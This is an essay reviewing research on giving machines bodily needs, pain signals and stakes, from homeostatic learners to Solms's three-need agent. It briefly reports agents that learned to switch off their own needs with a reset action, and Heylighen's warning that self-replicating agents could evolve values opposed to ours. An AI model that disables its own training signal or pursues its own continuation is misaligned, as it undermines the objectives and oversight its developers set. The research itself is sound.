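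The argument builds on an older complaint by the philosopher John Haugeland, who objected in a 1979 essay on understanding natural language that computers "don't give a damn". Lecture notes on the essay, Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, explain that some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment is like. Someone translating such a story into German has to see why an event was embarrassing, and so needs a sense of self that events can diminish. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies this to large language models and argues that understanding requires caring about the world and being able to take responsibility.

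Haugeland was asking for more than upkeep. Embarrassment, for example, can be deep even when a person is in no physical danger, and a robot could look after its battery perfectly without ever feeling it. Lemelin also criticises "additive" theories, roughly those that treat care as an extra part joined to a system that already thinks. Haugeland's followers would probably make the same criticism of the 2022 experiment, because it started with an ordinary image classifier.

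### Digits that change the learner

The classifier was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 80 and 60 units. It learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of labelled images. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error between its predictions and the correct labels. The learning rate, which controls the size of these adjustments, started at 0.005.

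Man and colleagues then let the digits affect the learning rate, much as food or poison affects an animal. The digits 0 to 4 lower it and the digits 5 to 9 raise it, in steps of a tenth. A 7 at the start would take the rate from 0.005 to 0.0055, and a 2 would take it to 0.0045. The network can also refuse the change. After every 100 items, it does the following:

1. It classifies a digit, and its answer determines whether the proposed change is up or down.
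2. It makes a copy of itself with the changed rate.
3. It tests the copy on recent data, the last 100 labelled items.
4. It accepts or rejects the change according to the copy's accuracy.

If the learning rate falls close to zero, the network can hardly learn anything, and if it climbs too high, each new example overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones. The design therefore meets the condition that Man and colleagues set for a real stake, which is that an agent's actions can impair the machinery it learns with.

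The team swapped labels during training so that the network had to adapt. After a swap of 2 and 7, for example, the correct answer for a handwritten 2 is "7", and the network has to unlearn the old answer. Machine-learning researchers call this *concept shift*. The team varied the number of swaps per epoch, which is one pass through the training data, and reported results for several rates, including zero, ten and 500. If an epoch covers the standard 60,000 training images, ten swaps means one every 6,000 images and 500 means one every 120, which is almost as often as the network tested itself.

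The team compared this homeostatic network with two control learners and ran 20 replicates. With no label swaps, the homeostatic network did slightly worse than ordinary learning. It did better when labels were swapped, and its advantage was greatest at the highest swap rates. It also did better when the swap rate changed over time. In a later abstract for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Man and colleagues make the modest claim that vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

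A simple learner of the kind that could play the gambling task shows why an adjustable rate would help here. Suppose it is tracking a quantity that suddenly jumps from 0 to 10. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation, its estimate after five observations is about 4.1. If it moves half of the way, its estimate is about 9.7. But when the quantity stays put and the observations are noisy, the faster learner does worse because it keeps chasing the noise. For a learning rate α, the variance of the estimate settles at

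α / (2 − α) × the variance of the noise

This gives about 0.05 for a rate of 0.1 and 0.33 for a rate of 0.5, so the faster learner's typical error is about two and a half times as large. A learner that can raise its rate when the world is changing and lower it when the world is stable should do better than one that can't. In a world that never changes, adjusting the rate helps little, and occasional bad adjustments could easily explain a small loss.

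### Whether the stake did the work

This explanation of the benefit requires only an adjustable learning rate and some way to tell whether an adjustment helped, not vulnerability. In the experiment, the network judges an adjustment by checking the copy's answers against labels that people supplied. Those labels provide the kind of outside score that the argument from upkeep was meant to replace.

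The network's relation to its "body" is also the reverse of an animal's. An animal has to recognise food correctly to keep its energy up, so its accuracy serves its body. The network doesn't have to keep its learning rate at any particular level, and the rate can take whatever value makes the network more accurate.

These decisions about the learning rate require very little accuracy, although Man and colleagues write that accurate recognition is "desirable to the agent itself" because it guides them. All five digits from 5 to 9 have the same effect, so a network that reads a 5 as a 9 still proposes the right change. It could misread every digit and still propose the right changes, as long as it confused each digit only with others that have the same effect. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, it proposes an increase where it should have proposed a cut, but the self-test can reject the increase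 if it does harm. For upkeep, the network only needs to distinguish images that speed up learning from images that slow it down. All finer distinctions between digits come from the labels.

The two controls don't separate the effect of the self-test from the effect of the digits. The experiment would be much more informative with a third control, a learner that runs the same self-test on changes unrelated to the digits. Every 100 items, it could toss a coin to choose between raising and lowering the rate, try the change on a copy, and keep it if the copy did well. Since the ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, the coin would produce roughly the same mix of proposed increases and cuts as the digits do. If this learner matched the homeostatic network, the self-test would explain the benefit, and the digits' effects on the learner would be unnecessary. If it did clearly worse, that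 would be evidence for the stake claim, that the signal must reflect the agent's own working order.

The team also didn't compare its network with standard methods for adjusting learning. Adam, one of the most common, gives each connection its own step size, based on running averages of recent corrections and of their squares. Adam might do badly when labels change every 120 images, since its averages would still reflect the old labels for a while. But without the comparison, nobody can tell whether the homeostatic design works better than existing methods or just does part of what they do in a more complicated way.

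In a changing environment, letting the data interfere with the network's own learning machinery did not make the network worse, although many engineers would expect it to. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can cope with this kind of vulnerability, but weak evidence that the vulnerability helps. A stronger test would base the decision on the agent's condition instead of on labels, as researchers have tried to do by defining reward in terms of bodily needs.

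### Values without a life to protect

Francis Heylighen, who studies self-organising systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, agrees with Man and Damasio about where values come from but draws a different conclusion about machines. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if the process stops, so it has to distinguish what supports the process from what threatens it. Even a single cell does this when its membrane lets food in and keeps toxins out.

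Heylighen also makes the argument from timing, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of *vicarious selectors*, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Pain is another selector, and the thought that a thorny bush would hurt is a later, more abstract one. Evolution kept adding selectors over billions of years, partly because each makes mistakes that others can correct.

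Language models have nothing like this history. A language model doesn't produce its own components, and it relies on the data centre's staff and equipment for the electricity it needs to keep running. In Heylighen's terms, it has "acquired preferences" but lacks "inherent values". On this account it therefore feels nothing, and a robot body wouldn't change that, because a machine of hard, inert parts isn't vulnerable in the way that living tissue is. Heylighen ties feeling to upkeep as firmly as Man and Damasio do, but accepts that sensors and motors could in principle solve the symbol grounding problem, so connecting words to things doesn't require upkeep.

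Heylighen also thinks that language models have got hold of something that earlier AI lacked, which is a sense of what is relevant. Without one, an agent has to consider far too many possibilities. Chess offers about 30 moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Philosophers and AI researchers know this difficulty as the *frame problem*. Animals avoid it because their values direct their attention to the few things that matter, such as a cracking twig that may mean a predator.

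A language model avoids it by predicting which words would plausibly come next. The people who wrote its training text mostly wrote about what mattered to them, so plausible continuations tend to be relevant. They also tend to reflect ordinary moral views. For example, a model will almost certainly not complete "Killing innocent people is" with "OK". Training on human ratings then makes the answers that people find useful more likely.

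Heylighen's argument supports the evaluation claim, that improvement needs some signal that separates better from worse, and counts against the stake claim as a claim about intelligence. If a model can learn from text what is relevant to humans, then something must have been at stake for somebody, but not necessarily for the model. The argument is less useful for predicting how long models will go without stakes of their own. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that language models already write code and training data that people use to train and run language models, which brings them close to meeting at least one definition of life. Heylighen would reply that a model doesn't do this to keep itself going. But the claim that a model does not produce its own components is already less true than it was, and Heylighen warns that agents that copied themselves independently could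 evolve values that conflict with ours.

### Whether borrowed relevance is enough for understanding

If a model's sense of relevance comes from people, the model may only be repeating the results of their understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write. The disagreement is partly due to people meaning different things by "understand".

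Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. In their account, a person can reach conclusions about the world by reading and can also experience the world directly. A model has only the route through human text. They count its output as sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of statements that the person takes from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally informed human could draw from reliable material. Suppose someone asks about Canberra, and the model replies that it is Australia's capital and lies on the coast. The answer fails because the claim about the coast isn't in P_human(h). Floridi and colleagues consider such failures inherent in how the models work, and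 call the models' competence derivative of human experience.

The description fits a model that answers from its training text alone, but it fits less well when the model can act. If a model writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, it gets information that no human author supplied. When an AI system proves a new theorem, it also goes beyond repeating what people wrote, although it learned its mathematics from them. People get most of what they know about history or distant countries from other people's accounts, and that doesn't rule out their understanding it.

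*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack. Upkeep alone wouldn't meet this requirement. The homeostatic network depends on digits, but it doesn't intend to tell anyone anything when it outputs a 7. Someone who accepts the argument needs to explain where intentions come from, and a body with needs is at most the start of an explanation.

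At the other extreme, *Language Models Model Language* (2025) holds that readers and models can nearly always infer meaning from the relations between words, so it is a mistake to demand grounding in physical reality. This accounts well for how much models can do with text alone, but less well for their mistakes. If a model's directions to a pharmacy lead someone down a dead-end street, the directions are wrong because of the street, even if the words fit together well.

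*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates meaning in the interaction rather than in the machine, and especially in the conditions under which people treat a message they receive as meaningful. That may explain why conversations with chatbots work, but it offers little help with an agent that works alone for hours, with nobody reading its messages, and still has to notice that its plan has failed.

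Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to offer the most useful distinction. They separate five things that people call grounding and argue that *referential* grounding, the link between an internal representation and the thing it represents, is central. A system can get this link from its history, if the right causal connections to the world shaped its representations. They think training on human feedback can provide such a history, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. They don't claim that such a model understands anything. By their standard, an ordinary digit classifier might well have grounded representations before anyone gave it a vulnerable learning rate, because labelled examples had already shaped them.

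The same approach may work for relevance. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, whose work Heylighen draws on, developed a theory of how people pick out what matters from an overwhelming amount of information. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns that theory into principles for organizing the large amounts of text that a model has to reason about. On this account, what is relevant depends on the task, and an agent discovers it by continuing to interact with its surroundings, both of which can be true of a machine that has nothing to lose.

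Borrowed relevance is therefore probably enough for much of what we ordinarily call understanding, such as explaining a passage, spotting what is missing from a plan or seeing which facts bear on a problem. It would not satisfy Haugeland, however well the system performed, because he wanted the outcome to matter to the system itself. It is also less useful where the world differs from what people have written. If someone swapped the labels for 2 and 7, a model that had read everything about handwritten digits would still get a 2 wrong at first. It would need fresh feedback, which the new labels provided in the 2022 experiment.

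## Reinforcement learners given bodily needs and a pain signal

Man and colleagues' network used labels supplied by people to evaluate each change to itself. A reinforcement learner can do without labels if its reward comes from the state of its own body. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposed a way to calculate such a reward, and later researchers have built on it.

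Each bodily need has a set point, the level at which the need is fully met. The agent's *drive* is the distance between its present condition and its set points, and its reward is the amount by which an event shortens that distance. With two needs and ordinary Euclidean distance, the formulas are

drive = √(d₁² + d₂²)

reward = drive before − drive after

where d₁ and d₂ are the two deficits. Suppose an agent has a hunger deficit of 6 and a thirst deficit of 1, so its drive is √37, or 6.08. Food worth 3 halves the hunger and lowers the drive to 3.16, which gives a reward of 2.92. The same food again removes the hunger but earns only 2.16. A third helping overshoots the set point, and the agent loses 2.16.

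The reward also depends on needs that the food doesn't meet. If the thirst deficit had also been 6, the first helping would have earned only 1.78. Real animals show a similar effect. Hunger, for example, reduces their interest in sex. Solms and colleagues object to adding needs together like this, but the formula gives a learner a single number to increase.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set points, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Without that discount, the total reward equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent that starved for a month and then ate would collect as much reward as one that ate every day.

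They also considered how an animal could learn to avoid states that would kill it the first time it entered them. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its set point, had learned nothing yet, and could move one unit at a time in either direction. Each step away from the set point increased its drive and so brought a small punishment. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. The simulation implements the argument from timing, with drive as the early warning. But the warning depends on danger building up gradually, so an agent whose first mistake was fatal would not get one.

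The simulation shows that the formula works, but not that it works better than an ordinary reward, because Keramati and Gutkin compared their agents with animals and not with other learners. The agent also had little at stake, since it could move as easily at 40 units from its set point as at 0. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) requires a homeostatic agent to have a vulnerable body, meaning that looking after itself gets harder as its condition worsens.

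### Needs that the agent can reset

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) compared an agent with and without needs on a small grid puzzle, in which it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the reward for reaching the goal, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs. Metoyer then gave the agent three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up an object, and opening or closing a door. The needs slowly grew back. When the agent was also rewarded for relieving them, all 20 runs succeeded.

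The controls weaken this as evidence for needs. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved the puzzle after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs did. The benefit therefore came from rewarding the agent once for the key and once for the door, which any designer could do without referring to needs. When Metoyer kept only the need to explore, agents solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs if the need grew slowly and in none if it grew faster, while agents with a standard novelty bonus solved it in 17. Man and colleagues would not count these needs as stakes, because leaving them unmet did the agent no damage.

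Metoyer also let some agents reset their needs to zero with a single action. Across four settings, these agents solved the puzzle in only 2 of 80 runs, while agents without the action solved it in 71. They failed even though, on every layout that Metoyer checked, the best solutions gave more reward than relief could. Those solutions gave at least 1.46, while the relief in one episode can never exceed the starting drive of 0.75.

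The agents never learned the task. They kept acting almost at random, and in two of the four settings they pressed the reset less often than they would have by chance. A likely reason is that their needs stayed close to zero, so picking up the key or opening the door no longer brought them much reward.

A penalty of 0.1 for each reset brought success back to 20 out of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 brought it only to 3. Brand's patient Charles had a similar option and faced almost no penalty when he unplugged the wire that gave him shocks. A bodily signal can help a learner only while meeting the need is easier than switching off the signal.

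### Pleasure that isn't tied to need

Animals don't measure relief directly either. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same water straight to their stomachs, although it relieved their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste how well a drink will meet the body's needs. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

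Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, asked whether pleasure has to follow need at all. They used Nao, a small humanoid robot, with simulated needs for food and drink that grew steadily. The robot "died" if either deficit reached 100. It could reduce its deficits by walking to red and green balls and reaching for them. It chose between eating and drinking by comparing two motivations, each calculated as

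motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

Here the cue is how large the matching ball looks to the robot's camera, and α is the level of pleasure. Suppose the robot has a hunger deficit of 30 and a thirst deficit of 40, and sees only a food ball, with a cue of 1. If α is 0.1, its hunger motivation is 33 and it looks for a drink. If α is 0.6, its hunger motivation is 48 and it eats.

In three conditions α stayed fixed, at 0.1, 0.35 or 0.6. In a fourth, it rose from 0.1 whenever the robot's interaction with its surroundings improved, such as when it began to eat, and then faded. Each condition had ten runs of up to six minutes. In an easy arena every robot survived, and those with the highest fixed α kept their deficits lowest. In a harder arena, where a box separated the food from the drink, the number of deaths was:

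| Pleasure | Deaths in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 9 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 4 |
| Rising with relief | 5 |

Constant, moderate pleasure that carried no information about the robot's needs therefore did at least as well as pleasure that tracked them. Pleasure helped mainly by keeping the robot at a resource long enough to eat enough. Too much pleasure drew the robot to things it didn't yet need. Pleasure that followed relief had one advantage, because it made the robot persist while eating without making it much more distractible at other times. Lewis and Cañamero had not tuned that version, so a tuned one might have done best.

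In another arena where drink was scarce, the robot died in four of ten runs when its pleasure depended only on need, but in only one when drinking also gave a fixed extra dose of pleasure. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. The robot also didn't learn during the experiments, so they show how a pleasure signal can improve choices, but not whether it improves learning.

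### Learning about reward and punishment separately

Tomasik speculated that brains may have separate systems for reward and punishment. An algorithm called MaxPain gives a machine the same arrangement. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it works:

1. It splits the reward into a positive part and a negative part.
2. One learner estimates the future reward, assuming that the agent will take the best actions.
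3. Another estimates the future punishment, assuming that the agent will take the worst ones.
4. The agent acts on a mixture of the two, seeking the first and avoiding the second.

The pessimism in the third step considerably changes what the agent learns. Suppose hitting a wall carries a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. An ordinary learner assigns no penalty to standing next to the wall, because its best next action is to walk away. For MaxPain's punishment learner, the worst next action is to hit the wall, so stepping onto the neighbouring square has a value of −0.9 and stepping onto the square before that has a value of −0.81. The agent learns to stay well away from walls, which is useful if it sometimes moves at random.

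Wang and Uchibe tested later versions of the algorithm in three mazes on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range sensor. The robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. DQN, a standard learner with a single reward, took the longest routes and collided most. SoftDMP, a descendant of MaxPain that uses neural networks, reduced collisions quickly in early training. Wang and Uchibe's own version, which lets the reward learner and the punishment learner influence each other as they learn, was slightly slower at first, but its collision rate was more stable.

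Since every agent experienced the same goals and collisions, neither extra information nor more frequent reward can explain the results. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of separate learning, but the MaxPain agents differed from DQN in other ways too. They stored experiences for their two learners in separate memories, and in a grid-world test, separate memories alone sped up learning and reduced collisions.

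Another single-reward learner, SQL, also collided much less than DQN, although its routes were longer than those of the MaxPain learners. SQL averaged over the possible next actions instead of assuming the best one. This caution therefore seems to provide much of the safety, and a designer can add it without a separate pain channel. Wang and Uchibe tuned their own version for these experiments but took the settings for SQL and softDMP from earlier work, so their version's lead over those two may be slightly overstated.

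### An agent that infers its own pain

In MaxPain, the environment supplies the punishment, but in *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) had an agent work out for itself whether it was in pain. The agent lived on a 7-by-7 grid with food in one square. It received a reward of 1 for each step it spent on the food square and 0 elsewhere.

The agent didn't learn from this reward directly. It first calculated its "happiness", a weighted sum of up to three parts: the food reward itself, how the outcome compared with what the agent had expected, and how it compared with a fixed level of aspiration. It then processed the result as follows:

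1. If its happiness was below zero, it recorded a "noxious" observation, and otherwise a "harmless" one.
2. From the observations so far, it calculated the probability that it was in a hidden state called "pain". This probability is its *pain-belief*.
3. It multiplied the pain-belief by a weight and subtracted the result from its happiness. It learned from what was left, its "well-being".

In the model of normal pain, the agent makes a noxious observation 80% of the time when it is in pain and 10% of the time when it is not. Pain has a 30% chance of lasting another step. After a long run of harmless observations, the probability the agent assigns to being in pain settles at about 0.05. One noxious observation raises it to 0.67, and the next harmless one lowers it to 0.07.

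In the model of chronic pain, pain has an 80% chance of lasting another step, and the agent has a 60% chance of a noxious observation whether or not it is in pain. The agent therefore can't use these observations to infer whether it is in pain, and the probability it assigns to being in pain stays at about 0.78 whatever it observes.

Petrowski and Gašić compared agents with no pain, normal pain and chronic pain. For each version of happiness, they searched through many settings and reported the best agent, averaged over 300 runs. When the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps, the average number of steps at the food, out of 5,000, was:

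| Parts of happiness used | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food reward only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expectation only | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
| Aspiration only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Pain almost doubled the score of the agent that had only the food reward, and chronic pain raised it further. The gains were smaller when the food never moved. In that case, the agent spent 1,859 of its 2,500 steps at the food when it had no pain signal, 2,280 with normal pain and 2,266 with chronic pain.

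The gains don't come from the agent's knowledge of its own condition, because the chronic version has no such knowledge and just receives the same penalty at every step. Normal pain is almost as uninformative in the top row of the table, where happiness is never negative. Every observation there is harmless, so the pain-belief stays at about 0.05.

A constant penalty can still help an agent explore. Agents commonly start by rating every action at 0. If food disappears from a square the agent has learned to value, the square's value shrinks towards 0 but stays above the value of actions the agent has never tried. A penalty at every step eventually pushes the square's value below 0, and the agent tries something else. The pain-free agent had to find new food largely by accident, and its best version made 10% of its moves at random, compared with 1% for the agents with pain.

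The aspiration level has the same effect as pain because it also subtracts a fixed amount at every step, so adding pain raised the scores of agents that already had an aspiration level by at most about 5%. The experiment therefore shows that this subtraction helps agents explore, and that it works equally well when it is called an aspiration level instead of pain.

Petrowski and Gašić also compare the chronic agent's behaviour with addiction. The agent found food more quickly after a move, but its well-being was negative for most of its life and rose to about zero only while it was at the food. They interpret this as a search for relief.

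But the same behaviour is compatible with very high total well-being. At the agents' discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every correct value estimate by 100. If a designer also raised the agent's starting estimates by 100, it would make exactly the same choices throughout its life while its well-being stayed positive. The resemblance to addiction therefore depends on which reward level the designer sets as zero. Giving agents chronic pain was also risky. Among agents whose happiness combined the food reward with expectation, the worst performers in the search had chronic pain.

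### A damage signal with no penalty

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) comes closer to separating the information a pain signal carries about the body from how bad it is. It simulates floor layers whose knees wear out at different, unknown rates. Workers without any damage signal could work until an average age of 55.2. A signal from the knee raised this to 59.6 if the worker remembered which tasks had caused it, but only to 56.2 if the worker forgot from one period to the next. Forgetful workers went back to heavy work 6.6 times per career because the signal faded whenever they stopped.

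The signal helped agents much less if they had already trained on many simulated bodies. It gave them only 0.65 extra years and slightly reduced their output, because they had already learned to be careful in training. A damage signal is most useful when an agent has no other way to learn about its body.

Maass also simulated a fleet of machines, each unable to tolerate one kind of work. A machine's third incident put it out of service for good. Trained agents with the signal and a memory lost 15% of their machines. Those without the signal lost 55%, and those without the memory lost 53%. When Maass kept both but removed the penalty for damage from the reward, the agents lost 9%, which was not significantly different from 15%.

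Maass likens this last version to pain asymbolia, in which people feel pain but don't mind it. Unlike those people, the machines came to no extra harm. A machine that breaks down stops earning, so the ordinary reward already gave the agent a reason to prevent damage. The result is evidence that a damage signal doesn't need a negative value of its own. It doesn't count against the stake claim, since the agent's earnings still depended on keeping the machine working.

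### Error signals as a form of suffering

The computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen would say that all these learners had something like suffering before anyone gave them a pain signal. In *Painful intelligence* (Hyvärinen, 2024), suffering is mainly frustration, the failure to get something the agent wanted or expected. Its function is to signal an error so the agent can learn from it. Any system that processes information can produce such a signal, and Hyvärinen accepts that a machine might do so without consciously feeling anything.

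The book's chapter *Suffering due to self-needs* ties the suffering signal to reward prediction errors. If an agent expects a reward of 8 and gets 5, the error is −3, and the agent is frustrated even though it has gained something. Many learners also store their experiences and replay them, as people do when they brood, and each replay repeats the error. The chapter describes self-preservation as a lasting desire that threats can frustrate, and curiosity as an internal reward that helps an agent explore.

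Hyvärinen argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent can't avoid this kind of suffering, because the world is too complicated to predict and learning needs errors. This is a strong case for the evaluation claim, that improvement needs a signal that separates better from worse. It gives less support to the stake claim, since a program that predicts tomorrow's rainfall also learns from its errors and has nothing to lose. Hyvärinen's account counts against the feeling claim, because an error can drive learning whether or not anyone feels it.

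Prediction errors also seem to leave out an important part of pain. Once an agent like Petrowski and Gašić's has learned to expect the same penalty at every step, that penalty no longer produces an error. But people with chronic back pain still hurt even when they know exactly how bad the pain will be. Hyvärinen could reply that they are frustrated because they still want the pain to stop, but that frustration would come from a lasting gap between what they want and what they have, which is closer to Keramati and Gutkin's drive than to a prediction error.

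## The Solms team's agent with three competing needs

Hyvärinen accepts that a machine could register frustrated wants without feeling anything. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks the right kind of machine would feel. His team is building a simulated agent that has to satisfy three competing needs to stay "alive", and hopes to show that the agent feels its needs and acts on those feelings. Of the attempts to give a machine something like affect, this one most directly tests whether a machine can feel.

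### Feeling as a guide when habits fail

Solms and colleagues rely on the argument from timing, in which feeling lets an animal in a burning building know whether its actions are helping while it can still change course. The signal must be good or bad from the animal's own point of view, since a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal but not for the universe. It must also keep different needs apart, and it must be selective, because an animal can deliberately pursue only a few things at once. For example, a lecturer's bladder fills throughout a long lecture, but the lecturer usually notices only at the end, when they can do something about it. Solms and colleagues hold that a state with all these features simply is a feeling.

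Solms defended this view in a podcast interview, PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025). He said that people can recognise a face or remember a word unconsciously, but nobody can feel something without feeling it. That is true by definition, but the animal in the fire only needs to detect that things are getting worse and change what it is doing. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent did that with a calculated drive.

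Solms also points out that damage to as little as two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can put a person in a coma, and that electrical stimulation of the same region produces very intense emotions. Children born without a cortex still startle, giggle when tickled and howl when something hurts. He concludes that raw feeling is the basic form of consciousness and that perception and thought depend on it. This is fairly good evidence that consciousness and emotion are closely linked in mammals, but it doesn't show whether a program that did the brainstem's job would be conscious too.

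### Why the needs cannot simply be added

Suppose an animal in the burning building rates its overheating and its suffocation at 8 out of 10 each. If these were amounts of the same thing, its total need would be 16 out of 20, and it could lower the total by avoiding the flames while ignoring its need for air, but it would then suffocate. Solms and colleagues conclude that an organism must treat each need as a separate category.

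The danger is easy to reproduce with numbers. Say that either need kills the animal when it reaches 10, and that the animal has two options:

| Option | Overheating | Suffocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouch in a cool, smoky corner | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Crawl towards the door | 7 | 7 | 14 |

An animal that minimised the sum of its needs would choose the corner and die, because the sum leaves out the limit on each need. Solms and colleagues are right that a sensible agent has to take those limits into account.

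But it can do so with a single number. If the designer adds a penalty of 500 whenever any need reaches its limit, the corner scores 513 and the door 14, so the agent crawls towards the door. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that an agent must choose between plans by one criterion. They use *expected free energy*, which the agent calculates from a model that keeps the needs distinct.

They also suggest that separate categories of need may be the evolutionary origin of *qualia*, the particular ways experiences feel. Hunger does feel different from thirst, but a spreadsheet also keeps height and weight in separate columns, and nobody thinks the columns feel different to it. The argument is a good reason to build an agent with several distinct needs, but it is weak evidence that the agent will feel them.

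### Expected free energy

In the interview, Solms described free energy roughly as average prediction error, and expected free energy as the same thing calculated for the future. An agent that minimises it prefers plans that are likely to lead to the observations it wants, and also plans that will tell it something it doesn't know. Leaving out a constant, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

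expected preference + expected information

and expected free energy is the negative of this score. The idea belongs to *active inference*, a theory on which perception, learning and action all serve to make an organism's predictions and observations agree.

The two parts compete in an early version of the agent. In *Sophisticated Learning*, Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) put it in a grid of 100 squares with one source each of food, water and sleep. The sources moved with the season, which the agent could see only by climbing a hill in the middle of the grid. The agent's preference was −1 for an empty square and, for food, the number of steps since it last ate.

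In a simplified case, the agent plans only one move and considers the four seasons equally likely. It can step onto the hill or onto a square that has food in one season out of four. The hill has no food, so the agent's preference for it is −1, but stepping there reveals the season, which adds ln 4, or 1.39, for information and brings the total to 0.39. The food square reveals less about the season and adds only 0.56. If the agent ate two steps ago, its expected preference for the food square is (0.25 × 2) − (0.75 × 1) = −0.25, and the total is 0.31, so it climbs the hill. If it last ate ten steps ago, the food square's total rises to 2.31, and the agent goes there instead.

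The agent therefore explores when its needs are mild and stops when they become urgent. This behavior is sensible, and the calculation behind it requires only probabilities and a list of preferences.

### How the agent works

The architecture that Solms and colleagues describe runs in a loop:

1. A simulator keeps track of the true state of the agent's body and surroundings.
2. It gives the agent only a limited set of readings from each.
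3. From these readings and its past experience, the agent works out how likely the various states of its body and surroundings are.
4. It gives priority to the need that seems most pressing, taking into account its other needs and the opportunities it expects to meet.
5. It chooses a plan for meeting that need and handles the others with fixed routines.
6. As it acts, it compares what happens with what it expected. Its confidence in the plan rises or falls, and it revises the plan or its priorities.

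The boundary in the second step is a *Markov blanket*, which means that the body and world can affect the agent's calculations only through the readings, and the agent can affect the body and world only through its actions. Solms and colleagues consider this very important because the agent can be wrong about its own body, so its view of its needs can differ from the facts. They identify the agent's affect with its changing confidence that it is on course to survive, and say that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself would have no subjective side.

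By that standard, Hodson and colleagues' agent lacked something essential, because it knew exactly how long it had gone without each resource. It was uncertain only about the season and where things were.

### What the team has measured

Solms and colleagues report no experimental results of their own, so the performance figures come from other papers by overlapping teams. Hodson and colleagues gave each agent up to 100 steps per trial and ended the trial early if it went 22 steps without food, 20 without water or 25 without sleep. They compared their new algorithm, sophisticated learning, with an earlier version and with a reinforcement learner that used the same method of searching through future moves. By the fortieth trial, the estimated average survival was:

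| Agent | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 40.8 |
| Earlier active inference version | 37.7 |
| Reinforcement learner | 30.3 |
| Reinforcement learner with a bonus for rarely visited squares | 27.6 |

The new algorithm did better because it could plan its actions in order to learn. For example, after finding food, it often went to the hill to check the season and work out when food would be on that square again. The simple exploration bonus hurt performance because it treated the hill like any other rarely visited square. When the agents already knew everything about the environment, the reinforcement learner did better than the earlier active inference agent, which probably wasted time on the hill.

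These results are useful for understanding exploration, but they are weak evidence about needs, because all four agents had to meet the same needs within the same limits. The agent's "death" was also very different from an animal's. The agent kept what it had learned for the next trial, so it could die dozens of times and become better at surviving. Hunger never damaged its ability to plan or learn, and Man and colleagues count something as a real stake only if it can do such damage.

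In later experiments, reported in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues gave the agent noisy readings of hunger, thirst and suffocation, though suffocation could not kill it in this version. One agent received correct readings 65% of the time for every need. Another concentrated on the need it judged most urgent, which raised the accuracy of that reading to 90% and lowered the others to about 57%. The second agent survived to the end of 41.4% of its trials, compared with 19.9% for the first. An agent that concentrated on its least urgent need did worse than the first.

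Setting priorities clearly helped, at least in this small world. But a fixed rule of always attending to hunger did just as well on easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem. When hunger and thirst alternated as the main danger, survival was 23.5 percentage points higher with changing priorities than with the fixed rule. The team had switched off the agent's search for information, so this benefit didn't depend on curiosity.

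### The same behaviour from several rewards

Solms said in the interview that his agent's conflicting needs are "not just a reward function like in reinforcement learning". But reinforcement learners can also have several conflicting rewards, and Hodson and colleagues themselves describe their agent's preferences as a "multi-objective reward function", which included a penalty of 500 for exceeding any limit.

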